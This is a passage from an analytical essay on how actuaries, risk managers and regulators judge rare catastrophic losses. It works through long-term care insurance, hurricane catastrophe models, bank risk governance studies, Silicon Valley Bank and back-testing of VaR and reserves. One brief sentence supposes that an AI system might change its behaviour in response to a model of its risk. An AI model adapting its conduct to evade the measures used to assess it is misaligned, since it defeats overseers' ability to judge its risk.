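Actuaries in the field knew about some of this by 1997. Thomas Foley, an actuary who worked for North Dakota's insurance regulator, told *The Actuary* that more than one company had requested higher premiums because customers were keeping their policies, even though claims were not unusual. He described one insurer whose average premium had risen from $900 in 1987 to over $7,000, and he expected it to pass $10,000 that year. In 2000 the Wall Street Journal reported steep increases at two insurers, Conseco and Penn Treaty. *Lapse-supported pricing* (2000) explains that many of the customers could not afford the new premiums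 and were by then too old or ill for another insurer to accept them.

A later Society of Actuaries study put voluntary lapses between 1985 and 2005 at 5.5%, down from 7.4% in the Society's 2002 report. ThinkAdvisor's *LTC Claims Doubled From 2001 To 2005, SOA Finds* (2008) adds that insurers generally admitted they had overestimated lapses and charged too little. The losses continued for years. A Pennsylvania court ordered Penn Treaty into liquidation in 2017. In January 2018 General Electric, which had reinsured many old policies, announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion and said it would have to add about $15 billion to its reserves over seven years.

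### Why so many made the same mistake

Shared training may have made long-term care actuaries more likely to borrow missing inputs from the same place. Most qualified through the same society, whose candidates read the same texts. The society later produced an official text on the subject, *Pricing Long Term Care* (Litow and Schmitz, 2003).

But common data explains more of the agreement among actuaries than training does. Gary Corliss, who chaired the society's committee on long-term care experience, recalled in 1997 that everybody had started from the same public studies while watching what competitors offered. Training alone did not make actuaries agree. In the same conversation, Corliss expected premiums to rise, while Loida Abraham of the insurer John Hancock hoped they would fall.

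Competition then favoured insurers that made optimistic assumptions. An actuary who assumed that 1% of customers would lapse had to propose a higher price than rivals who assumed 5%, so the company would have sold few policies. The insurers that sold the most cover were likely to be those that had underestimated its cost the most.

Agreement among experts is also less reassuring when they share errors. Suppose ten actuaries estimate the same cost, and each is typically wrong by 20%. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten estimates is typically wrong by only about 6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 18%, which is barely better than a single estimate. A regulator who saw ten similar prices for long-term care insurance could easily have taken them as independent confirmation when they all reflected the same error.

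The remedies have mostly been better data and more caution. From 2000, model rules for state regulators called for the actuary to certify that a new policy's premiums would be enough under moderately adverse experience, without planned increases. Actuaries have since proposed new mortality and lapse tables for minimum reserves. The lapse assumption draws on experience from 2000 to 2011, according to the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *Long-Term Care Insurance Mortality and Lapse Study*. So the gap in the records has closed, about 25 years after the first large sales and at the expense of policyholders and shareholders. Learning this way cannot work for a risk whose first loss could be unrecoverable.

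### Hurricanes before and after Andrew

Before the 1990s, American insurers typically priced hurricane cover by averaging a few decades of past claims. Southeast Florida had no major hurricane between 1966 and 1991, while its population grew quickly. The claims records therefore contained few severe storms and came from a time when there were far fewer houses.

This can be misleading. For example, an insurer might cover $2 billion worth of homes on a coast where three kinds of storm are possible.

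| Storm | Chance per year | Share of value destroyed | Loss | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 1% | $20 million | $1.0 million |
| Strong | 1% | 10% | $200 million | $2.0 million |
| Extreme | 0.2% | 40% | $800 million | $1.6 million |

The true average cost is $4.6 million a year. But there is a 74% chance that 25 years of claims include no strong or extreme storm. In that case, the insurer would expect to pay about $1 million a year, less than a quarter of the true average, even with correct calculations.

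Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on August 24, 1992. It cost insurers about $15.5 billion, several times as much as any earlier hurricane, and about eleven insurers failed. Applied Insurance Research, a small firm that Karen Clark had founded in 1987 to build catastrophe models, estimated within hours that the loss might exceed $13 billion. Many in the industry did not believe the estimate. After the claims arrived, insurers and reinsurers quickly adopted catastrophe models.

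A catastrophe model has four main parts:

1. Hazard. The model contains thousands of simulated storms, each with a track, a wind speed at every location and a yearly probability. Modellers base these on meteorology and on records of storms that go back to the 19th century, much further than usable claims.
2. Exposure. This is a list of the insured buildings, with their location, value and type of construction.
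3. Vulnerability. Engineers estimate what share of a building's value a given wind speed would destroy.
4. Financial terms. The model applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance to work out who pays.

For each storm, the model calculates the damage to every building, adds it up and applies the terms of the contracts. Ranking the results by size gives the chance that losses will exceed any given amount, including amounts larger than any loss on record.

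In *Forecasting What Has Never Happened*, Nguyen and Orfanos (2026) contrast physical models with credibility theory, which only interpolates between past results. A physical model can extrapolate because the equations for air and water still hold in a storm stronger than any observed.

Sun and colleagues trained a weather model to learn patterns from past data, without solving physical equations, and removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from that data. The model then failed to forecast storms of the top category. When they removed strong storms only from the Atlantic and kept those in the Pacific, the model forecast strong Atlantic storms much better. Experience can therefore stand in for a missing local record only if the same process has already happened elsewhere.

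Physical models have weaknesses too, because small errors in the hazard become large errors in the estimated loss. If damage rises with the cube of wind speed, a model that gives 45 metres per second for a gust of 50 understates the damage by 27%. Even with a good model, coastal insurance may cost more than people can pay. Oursler's *'Interesting Times'* recounts that many insurers left Louisiana after hurricanes in 2020 and 2021 produced 800,000 claims worth $22 billion.

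### Who checks the model?

These models left actuaries with an awkward problem. Their signature was on the price, but the price now depended on meteorology and engineering that most of them had never studied. The American profession responded in 2000 with Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38, on using models outside the actuary's area of expertise. An actuary who used such a model had to:

- decide how far it was appropriate to rely on experts
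- have a basic understanding of the model
- evaluate whether the model suited the intended purpose
- determine that someone had properly validated it
- decide how to use its results.

The profession revised the standard in 2021 to cover catastrophe modelling in all areas of actuarial practice. The rule is sensible for generalists because it requires them only to know enough to question a meteorologist and to take responsibility for relying on the answer. Equitable's actuaries had no comparable rule about law. The rule's weakness is that it requires only a "basic" understanding, and an actuary can understand a hurricane model in outline without knowing whether its wind speeds are 10% too low.

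Florida added a stronger check in 1995, when its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. The commission decides whether hurricane models are good enough for insurers to use in setting home insurance rates. Its members include actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician, a computer scientist, a structural engineer and an expert in insurance finance, as well as state officials and the state's advocate for insurance consumers. The commission publishes standards for each discipline. A team of specialists then visits the modelling company and examines material the company keeps secret from competitors. No profession can approve a model on its own, so an assumption that all actuaries share must still satisfy an engineer and a meteorologist.

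This kind of review also gives some protection against commercial pressure. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* quotes an anonymous modeller who told the Financial Times that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. This is one person's opinion, but the incentive is real, and it does harm even if every model is right on average. If three such models have independent errors of typically 30%, an insurer that always picks the lowest estimate will underestimate its losses by about 25% on average.

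The commission limits this by excluding bad models, but an insurer can still choose the accepted model that suits it best. Requiring insurers to average all the accepted models would remove most of the advantage of shopping around. It would also spread the influence of any error the models share.

### Planetary solvency

Climate change is even further outside actuaries' records than hurricanes were. In January 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter published *Planetary Solvency*, which applies the methods of insurance supervision to human society as a whole. Just as a solvency test checks whether an insurer could survive a very bad year, the report assesses whether the natural systems that people depend on could continue to support them. It also proposes regular risk assessments for governments, much like the ones that actuaries prepare for boards.

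Its best-known claim is that the world economy could lose 50% of its output between 2070 and 2090 unless governments act. The report also criticises economic models that estimate the damage from 3°C of warming at as little as 2% of output. It argues that such estimates mislead politicians about the danger because they leave out tipping points, mass migration and conflict.

Actuaries argue, with good reason, that anyone who wants to avoid ruin should start with the outcomes that would cause it and work backwards to how they might happen. Leaving out a danger because it is hard to model amounts to assuming that it will cost nothing. Regulators ask insurers about more than their most likely result, because policyholders need insurers to survive the unlikely ones too.

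There are also strong objections to the 50% figure. It describes something that could happen, with no probability that anyone could check, whereas a 1-in-200-year loss is at least meant to be a measurement. Economists can argue that their lower estimates come from observed relationships between temperature and output, but nobody has observed a modern economy at 3°C of warming, so their models extrapolate well beyond the data, as actuaries did with lapse rates. The actuarial profession also stands to gain if governments believe they need its advice about the planet.

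Some actuaries doubt that probabilities are useful for such risks. Oursler cites Sam Gutterman, who wrote in 2020 that events such as the pandemic and climate change make it hard to maintain that probability distributions can represent the future. She also cites Rod Lester's view that setting probabilities for highly uncertain but material events is virtually impossible. If they are right, planetary solvency can still help governments find dangerous possibilities and compare ways of avoiding them, but it can't accurately rank those possibilities by likelihood.

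Of the parts of a catastrophe model, damage is the hardest to estimate for whole societies. *Planetary Solvency* was written with climate scientists, who have physical theory and long records of the hazard. Exposure is also fairly well known, since it consists of people, farms and cities. But there is no equivalent of engineering for estimating what share of its output a country loses when harvests fail for three years running, or whether its government survives. *Planetary Solvency* relies mostly on judgment for this part, which produces its largest losses.

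### What stood in for the missing losses

The clearest improvement among these cases is in hurricane insurance. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina cost insurers roughly $40 billion, more than twice as much as Andrew, yet it caused few of them to fail. Catastrophe models were only part of the reason. After Andrew, investors put billions of dollars into new reinsurers in Bermuda, Florida set up a state fund to reinsure hurricane losses, and insurers raised deductibles. Many models also did badly on the flooding that followed Katrina. But much of the new capital went to companies that used catastrophe models to set prices, and these companies could hardly have priced extreme storms from claims alone.

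The modellers succeeded by dividing a loss that had never happened into parts that people had already observed. No storm like Andrew had hit Miami as it stood in 1992, but meteorologists had measured strong winds elsewhere, and engineers had seen what such winds do to roofs. Specialists could test each part separately, and the Florida commission could ask different people to check each one.

Equitable's actuaries could have done the same. They had no record of an expensive annuity guarantee, but they had interest rates from the 1960s, evidence that people were living longer, and contracts that a lawyer could have reviewed. The calculation takes a few lines. Long-term care insurance was harder, because no theory predicts how many people will drop a policy, and the nearest data came from a product that customers treated differently. An early pricing actuary could still have tested a lapse rate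 of 1% and seen that the premium would be far too low.

Researchers can split up an AI catastrophe in this way only if they can build a causal model of one whose steps they can observe separately. An AI system might also change its behaviour in response to the model, a problem that hurricane modellers did not face.

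## Do firms with certified or expert risk oversight fare better?

Large American banks whose risk managers had high rank and pay fared better in the 2008 crisis than comparable banks, but banks with more financial experts on their boards often fared worse. Both findings come from statistical studies of dozens or hundreds of banks, which are a better guide than the stories of single firms such as UBS and AIG. However, none of these studies examines FRM holders separately, and the effect of good oversight is hard to separate from the effects of other traits of the banks that choose it.

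### Risk managers with power

The most detailed study of risk managers' standing comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They examined 72 bank holding companies, which together held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored a bank's risk management on six facts, mostly from its public filings:

1. whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole firm
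2. whether that person was an executive officer
3. whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
4. how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
5. whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
6. whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

They combined the six with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation between banks. The score doesn't measure what the chief risk officer knows, so a bank with an unqualified but well-paid officer would score higher than one with an expert in a junior position.

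Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's tail risk as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which is a form of expected shortfall. The average fall was 4.7%. This measure covers 12 or 13 days every year, so it is a much milder test than a 1-in-200-year loss.

A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5% and 13%, depending on the statistical model. A 13% reduction would lower the average fall on bad days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. The 13% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, so a permanent difference between banks, such as a long tradition of caution, can't explain it.

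It is less clear from the study how strong risk management helped. Powerful risk officers may have kept their banks out of risky mortgage securities. Banks with higher scores did seem to hold fewer of them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks. The study also split the score into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the risk committee. Lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the committee's quality, and higher profits mainly with the officer's pay. Over the longer period, neither part had a detectable link with tail risk when each bank was compared with itself. The study therefore does not show which of the six features a bank should adopt to copy the safer ones.

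A 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, which Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found that mortgage lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the pay going to top executives had lower default rates on the loans they made. This is better evidence on the mechanism because risk managers influence default rates more directly than they influence share prices.

Who a chief risk officer reports to may matter more than the officer's rank. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 American banks, whose shareholders lost 38% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to these losses. For 85 mostly larger banks, they also collected data on reporting lines. Shareholders' returns were about 24 percentage points higher than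 at other banks when the risk officer reported to the board of directors, and about 28 points lower when the officer reported to the chief executive.

These differences are enormous, but only seven banks were in the first group and six in the second. The model also had 16 explanatory variables for 85 banks, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the result. Its estimates for risk committees are also hard to believe. Banks with a separate risk committee had returns about 31 points lower, offset by about 5 points for each time the committee met in a year. Taken literally, a committee lowered returns unless it met at least seven times a year, and the average one met about four times. Something else about these banks probably explains the pattern.

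Aebi and colleagues conclude that chief risk officers should rank equally with chief executives and that both should ideally report to the board. One of the three researchers worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so the conclusion favors his own profession. It is still plausible, because a risk officer can hardly restrain a chief executive who controls their pay and career. Gontarek and Belghitar's *Risk governance* (2018) also supports giving boards a larger role. It finds that American banks performed significantly better after their boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

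### Financial experts on the board

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with a larger share of financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed slightly better, but performed much worse during it. In a 2010 version of the study, they found that the effect on crisis returns was stronger at larger banks. According to *So Much for Expertise*, Posner's law firm summary of the 2010 version, the losses outweighed the earlier gains, so shareholders of banks with more expert boards did worse over the full period.

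Aebi and colleagues found a relationship in the same direction using data they collected separately. In their large sample, returns during the crisis were about 4 points lower at banks where the share of directors with experience as bank or insurance executives was 10 percentage points higher.

Expertise might raise risk-taking because experts know what shareholders gain from it. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $95 of insured deposits and $5 of shareholders' money. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $15, which loses $2.50 on average. If the gamble succeeds, the shareholders have $15. If it fails, they lose their $5 and the deposit insurer pays the other $10. Their stake is therefore worth $7.50 on average if the bank gambles and $5 if it doesn't. A director who understands this and acts for shareholders will approve the gamble even though it loses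 money for shareholders and the insurer combined, while a less expert director might refuse it out of general caution.

Minton and colleagues favour a milder version of this explanation, in which the experts supported risks that made sense for shareholders at the time but turned out badly. They reject the idea that powerful chief executives picked friendly experts to approve whatever they wanted.

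Shareholders' interests can't be the whole explanation, though. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk without performing any better. Customers own these banks and cannot sell their stakes on a stock market, so the boards are under less pressure to take risks for the owners' benefit. Froneberg et al. suggest that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

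Expert directors may also feel less need for strong risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks whose independent directors had more financial experience had weaker risk management functions, and they interpreted directors' experience and risk management as substitutes. If so, a bank could lose more from weaker risk management than it gains from its directors' expertise.

Two studies conflict with this picture. Fernandes and Fich (2009) analysed 398 American banks and found that those whose outside directors had more financial experience earned better returns in the crisis, were less likely to fail and received smaller bailouts. Their shares also did better when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau and Thum (2024) stand by their 2009 finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards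 lost less in the crisis.

The German result is easier to reconcile with the others. German state-owned banks often had politicians on their supervisory boards, so Hau and Thum may have measured the harm done by directors who knew very little about banking. American studies mostly compare financial experts with successful people from other businesses. A board could need some financial knowledge and still take more risk as it adds experts. The American studies are harder to reconcile with each other, because they cover the same crisis in the same country. They must differ in which banks they include, whom they count as an expert or what else they adjust for. Minton and colleagues have the stronger case because Aebi and colleagues reached a similar result with other data, but a finding that can reverse when "expert" is defined differently is a poor basis for a rule about directors.

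### Actuaries who sign the reserves

The actuarial profession allows a more direct test, because researchers can check an insurer's reserves later. If an insurer sets aside $100 million for a year's accidents, and five years later its payments and remaining claims total $110 million, the reserves were $10 million too low. Researchers call this difference the reserve error and can calculate it for hundreds of insurers.

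Nearly every American property and casualty insurer needs an actuary's opinion, so there is no large group of similar insurers without one. Researchers instead compare different kinds of actuary, especially at struggling insurers, which have the most reason to understate their reserves because low reserves make them look solvent. *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management* (Gaver and Paterson, 2001) used data on 465 insurers to examine whether the pairing of auditor and actuary affected how much struggling insurers understated their reserves.

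*In-House Provision of Corporate Services* compares insurers whose own actuaries certify their reserves with those that hire outside actuaries. Financially weak insurers reserved too little on average in each year from 1999 to 2002, while healthy ones reserved slightly too much. Insurers that used their own actuaries had larger shortfalls than those that used outside ones, especially among weak insurers. A likely reason is that outside firms risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation with other clients if they approve reserves that prove too low.

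In-house and outside actuaries have to meet the same professional standards and accept the same conduct code, so the credential probably doesn't explain why outside actuaries' reserves are more adequate. The comparison doesn't prove that independence is the cause either, because an insurer that intends to understate its reserves may prefer to keep the work in-house, where it has more control. The evidence is also thin. *In-House Provision of Corporate Services* counts only two earlier papers on how reserve accuracy relates to the kind of actuary.

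Other outside checks have a mixed record. *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics* describes auditors and regulators as generally ineffective at detecting or reducing the manipulation of reserves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened financial reporting after the Enron scandal, seems not to have helped. Carrier Management (2013) reports that researchers found the same patterns of reserve error before and after it. However, Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) found that insurers report more conservative reserves after a state examination. More conservative reserves are safer for policyholders but not necessarily more accurate.

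Reserve errors also mostly concern ordinary claims that insurers settle within a few years. An actuary could estimate those claims very well and still have no idea how large a 1-in-200-year loss would be.

### Credentials as such

Aebi and colleagues came closest to testing credentials in a robustness check that widened their definition of directors with a finance background to include CFA charterholders, certified public accountants, fund managers and professors of finance, economics or accounting. These directors were still associated with lower crisis returns in every version of the model, but the relationship was statistically significant in only one. Because the group mixes charterholders with many other people, the result doesn't show whether the CFA itself makes a difference.

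A researcher could get better evidence on the FRM by comparing candidates who barely passed with candidates who barely failed. The two groups would have nearly the same ability, so later differences between them would probably come from holding the title. But this comparison would measure the title's effect on a person's career or influence at a bank, not whether people who know more about risk make better decisions.

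Bank failures are too rare to test directly whether certified risk officers help prevent them. Suppose a certified chief risk officer halved a bank's chance of failing in a crisis, from 2% to 1%. A researcher would need about 2,300 banks with such an officer and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. The United States had just over 5,000 bank holding companies at the end of 2007, so the study would need almost all of them, and it would need more if bank failures were correlated rather than independent. Researchers therefore mostly use share prices and profits, which vary enough to compare a few hundred banks but are weaker evidence about the risk of ruin.

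### Cautious banks and worried banks

All these studies face the problem that banks choose their own directors and risk managers. Imagine 100 cautious banks and 100 aggressive ones, with the cautious banks more likely to have a strong risk office. In a crisis, 10% of the cautious banks and 30% of the aggressive ones suffer a ruinous loss, whatever their risk office does.

| | Cautious banks | Aggressive banks | Ruinous losses |
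|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk office | 70 | 30 | 7 + 9 = 16 |
| Weak risk office | 30 | 70 | 3 + 21 = 24 |

Selection explains why banks with a strong risk office have a third fewer ruinous losses even though the office achieves nothing. Reverse causation can bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making experts appear to cause the losses they were hired to prevent. A bank may hire a chief risk officer or recruit expert directors because it expects trouble or plans to enter a dangerous business.

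Ellul and Yerramilli's own data suggest that selection is a serious problem. Banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management in later years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. A lasting culture seems to affect both the risks a bank takes and its risk office.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to get around the problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects a bank's losses only by changing its risk management. They used the average improvement in risk management between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. The results held up, but the method works only if whatever made those other banks improve did not also affect the bank's later risks in some other way. One likely cause, which they mention, was a 1999 law that let banks expand into new kinds of business. Large banks probably used that freedom more than small ones, so size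 could have affected later losses directly. They claim only that a bank's changing appetite for risk can't entirely explain their findings, which is fair.

Aebi and colleagues found no valid instrumental variable. They measured each bank's governance in 2006 and its returns afterwards, so the crisis can't have caused the governance. But a bank could have appointed a risk officer in 2005 because it was planning to take more risk.

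These banks also all went through the same housing crash, so a sample of hundreds provides far fewer than hundreds of independent tests. Features that helped in 2008 might not help in a crisis with another cause. Some probably would, since Aebi and colleagues found in their large sample that banks that did badly in 1998 also tended to do badly in 2007 and 2008, even though the two crises began very differently.

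### The American rule on risk committees

Despite this uncertain evidence, American law requires large banks to have some risk expertise on their boards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the risk committee of a large bank holding company must include at least one member with "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The committee must meet and receive reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly. Its chair can't have been an officer or employee of the company in the previous three years. The requirement applies to companies with at least $50 billion in assets, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025).

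The rule requires experience but no credential. A director can qualify without passing an exam, and holding the FRM isn't enough without experience at a large firm. The rule doesn't specify how much experience is needed or whether it must have been successful, so a former chief risk officer of a bank that collapsed in 2008 would seem to qualify. For some foreign banks, the rule in the eCFR is looser and accepts experience with "large, complex firms" of any kind.

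The requirement dates from the reforms after the crisis. In December 2011 the Federal Reserve proposed that banks with at least $10 billion in assets have a risk management expert on the committee, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) recounts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later proposed a similar requirement for banks of that size, for a member "experienced" in managing the risks of a comparable firm. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* notes that this wording is vague and that few large banks have directors with such a background. The FDIC withdrew its proposal in 2025.

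### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, well above the rule's threshold. Its customers had deposited large sums while interest rates were low, and the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the bank invested much of this money in long-term securities. When rates rose, the securities lost value. Most of the deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw them quickly.

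The danger was a basic one that candidates for Part I of the FRM learn to calculate. If market rates rise to 4%, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 per $100 of face value. A bank that holds half its assets in such bonds loses 10% of its assets on paper, which is more than many banks' entire capital.

The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". It found that senior managers failed to manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk, and that the board failed to hold them accountable. The bank had no chief risk officer for roughly a year while it was growing quickly, and did not tie executives' pay to risk management, according to a report in The Independent. The rule relies on regular reports from a chief risk officer, so even a very experienced director on the committee would have lacked a main source of information for much of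 the period that mattered.

An article published by GARP (2024) proposes that regulators require members of risk committees to have direct experience in bank risk management. Each committee would need someone with a background in market, interest rate or liquidity risk, as well as specialists in credit, operational and technology risk. This is much more specific than the current rule, and it would have put someone with relevant experience on Silicon Valley Bank's committee. But it would not have filled the vacant chief risk officer post or made the board more willing to confront its managers.

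The rule may have prevented failures at other banks, which would not have prompted reviews, so Silicon Valley Bank's failure doesn't prove that the rule is useless. In its first review of the bank, the Federal Reserve was also judging a failure of its own supervision. It criticised its supervisors, and later described that review as expedited and limited in scope. Its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces a new inquiry led by an outside firm, Starling.

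In May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's banking regulator wrote to the bank's directors about an assessment of the board's composition, its committees and how it held senior managers accountable. The bank failed less than ten months later, and the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not done enough about the weaknesses they identified there.

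## Can skill at judging rare events be measured at all?

A regulator can test a bank's estimates of its daily losses within a year, although a bad model often passes. The equivalent test of an insurer's estimate of its 1-in-200-year loss would take about six centuries. Quicker assessments of experts measure either accuracy on more ordinary questions or the quality of an argument, and neither guarantees good judgment about rare losses.

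### The Basel back-test

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced its test of VaR models in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Over about 250 trading days, the supervisor counts the exceptions, which are the days when the bank lost more than its one-day 99% VaR.

The current zones appear in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine in the amber zone, and one with ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier on the bank's modelled capital requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, rises with each exception in the amber zone, and reaches 2 in the red zone.

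The table uses the Committee's probabilities to compare models of different quality. Coverage, the share of days on which the loss stays within the estimate, should be 99%.

| True coverage | Average exceptions per year | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
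| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it has a 44% chance of finishing the year in the green zone. If supervisors rejected every model with three or more exceptions, this model would pass only 12% of the time, but they would also reject 46% of accurate models. The Committee chose three zones because no single limit keeps both errors low. It accepted that the test has limited power, but preferred it to relying on supervisors' judgment alone.

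With four years of data, or 1,000 trading days, the limit could be set so that accurate models still passed about as often as they do now but the 98% model passed only about 10% of the time. But few banks keep the same model and the same kinds of positions for that long.

Even a daily loss is somewhat hard to observe. Fees can offset trading losses and hide faults in the model, and trades during the day can cause losses the model was not meant to cover. Banks therefore also calculate what they would have gained or lost if they had kept the previous evening's positions, and the supervisor uses whichever method gives more exceptions.

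A good score can also be misleading. UBS had no exceptions from 1999 to 2006, when an accurate 99% model would have had about 20. The chance of an accurate model having none was roughly two in a billion, so UBS's estimates were almost certainly too high for ordinary days, yet they were far too low for 2007. The green zone has no minimum number of exceptions, so this record would have earned the best possible result.

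### Six hundred quiet years

For an insurer's 1-in-200-year loss, there is one observation a year instead of 250. The probability of 50 years without such a loss is 0.995⁵⁰, or 0.78, if the true annual rate is 1 in 200, and 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36, if it is 1 in 50. Fifty years without a loss would therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of about 2.1, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should then give the lower one a 68% chance. At least one loss in that time would favour the higher rate by a factor of about 2.9. Neither result comes close to establishing which rate is correct, and 50 years is longer than most careers.

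A record of n observations without a loss excludes a rate above p with 95% confidence only if (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For small p, n must be at least roughly three times the return period.

| Claimed frequency of the loss | Observations needed, with no such loss |
|---|---|
| 1 day in 20 | 59 days |
| 1 day in 100 | 299 days |
| 1 year in 10 | 29 years |
| 1 year in 200 | 598 years |
| 1 year in 10,000 | about 30,000 years |

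If one loss occurs during the test, the required record grows from 598 years to about 950. The test would also fail most good estimates. An actuary who correctly put the rate at 1 in 200 would have only a 5% chance of seeing 598 years without a loss. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be just 55%.

Without such a test, bad estimates can remain in use for a long time. In Hugh Miller's simulation for the Actuaries Institute, the lowest plausible estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss were actually losses that occur every few decades. An insurer whose supposed 1-in-200-year loss has a true return period of 30 years still has about an even chance of going 20 years without exceeding it. An actuary who used the uncertainty as an excuse for a lower estimate would probably retire before anyone could prove it, and Miller warns that actuaries must resist doing so.

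Regulators could try to save time by pooling insurers. A hundred of them observed for six years provide 600 insurer-years, which seems to be enough. But this works only if their losses are independent. Suppose each insurer really does have a 1-in-200 chance of a ruinous loss each year:

| Source of the losses | Chance that none of the 100 insurers has a ruinous loss in six years |
|---|---|
| Separate causes at each insurer | 5% |
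| Half the risk from a cause that hits all of them at once | 22% |
| All the risk from a cause that hits all of them at once | 97% |

If a hundred insurers would all fail in the same hurricane, watching them for six years is no more informative than watching one. Pooling their records also combines the work of many actuaries, so it might show that a method or a whole profession is too optimistic, but we would learn little from it about any one actuary.

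### Back-tests of insurers' reserves

Reserves provide a useful test because insurers eventually learn what their claims cost. Actuaries often use a method called bootstrapping to estimate a range for unpaid claims. They use past payments to estimate how claims usually grow from year to year. They then shuffle the differences between actual and expected payments to create thousands of alternative histories, and project future payments from each. If these ranges are reliable, actual payments should exceed the 90th percentile 10% of the time.

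Researchers applied this method to American homeowners' insurance, using data from the largest groups of insurers. For accidents in 2000, 46 of 75 insurers eventually paid more than their 90th percentile, when only seven or eight should have. For accidents in 1996, 45 of 76 paid less than their 10th percentile. Someone who tested only one of these years would have concluded that the method was either dangerously optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the year.

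The researchers then combined accidents from 1989 to 2002, which gave them 1,038 results. Payments were above the 90th percentile about 20% of the time and below the 10th about 30% of the time. About half of the results therefore fell outside a range that should have contained 80% of them. The method's ranges were also too narrow for most other kinds of insurance tested, although its estimates for private car insurance and medical liability tended to be too high.

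A likely explanation is that shuffling reproduces the random variation between claims but not the changes that affect all insurers together, such as inflation or new laws. When the researchers added an allowance for these shared changes, the ranges passed the back-test, but this is weak evidence because they had estimated the allowance from the outcomes used in the test.

Other tests found similar problems. A committee of the British actuarial profession simulated claims that satisfied every assumption of the models being tested. Outcomes still exceeded the bootstrap's 99th percentile 1% to 4% of the time, and exceeded the 99th percentile of the Mack model, another common model, 2% to 8% of the time. *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models* (Shapland, 2019) compared estimates for many data sets with outcomes up to nine years later. All the models it tested seemed to produce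 ranges that were too narrow.

These are tests of formulas, and actuaries usually adjust a formula's results using judgment. The adjustments don't always help. For accidents in 2000, American insurers' own estimates of total claims across seven kinds of insurance proved 12% too low after nine years, while a simple projection from past payments needed no correction. In other years the insurers did better than the projection.

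Even this unusually good data cannot properly test a 1-in-200 estimate. If the ranges were accurate, only about five of the 1,038 results would exceed the 99.5th percentile, and insurers' errors in the same year are far from independent. But the back-tests show that ranges can be badly wrong at the 90th percentile, where there is much more evidence, and this is a good reason to distrust more extreme percentiles from the same models.

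### When experts can learn from experience

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions were often wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals, such as firefighters, who often had excellent intuitions. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they agreed on two main conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have enough practice to learn those clues, with prompt and clear feedback.

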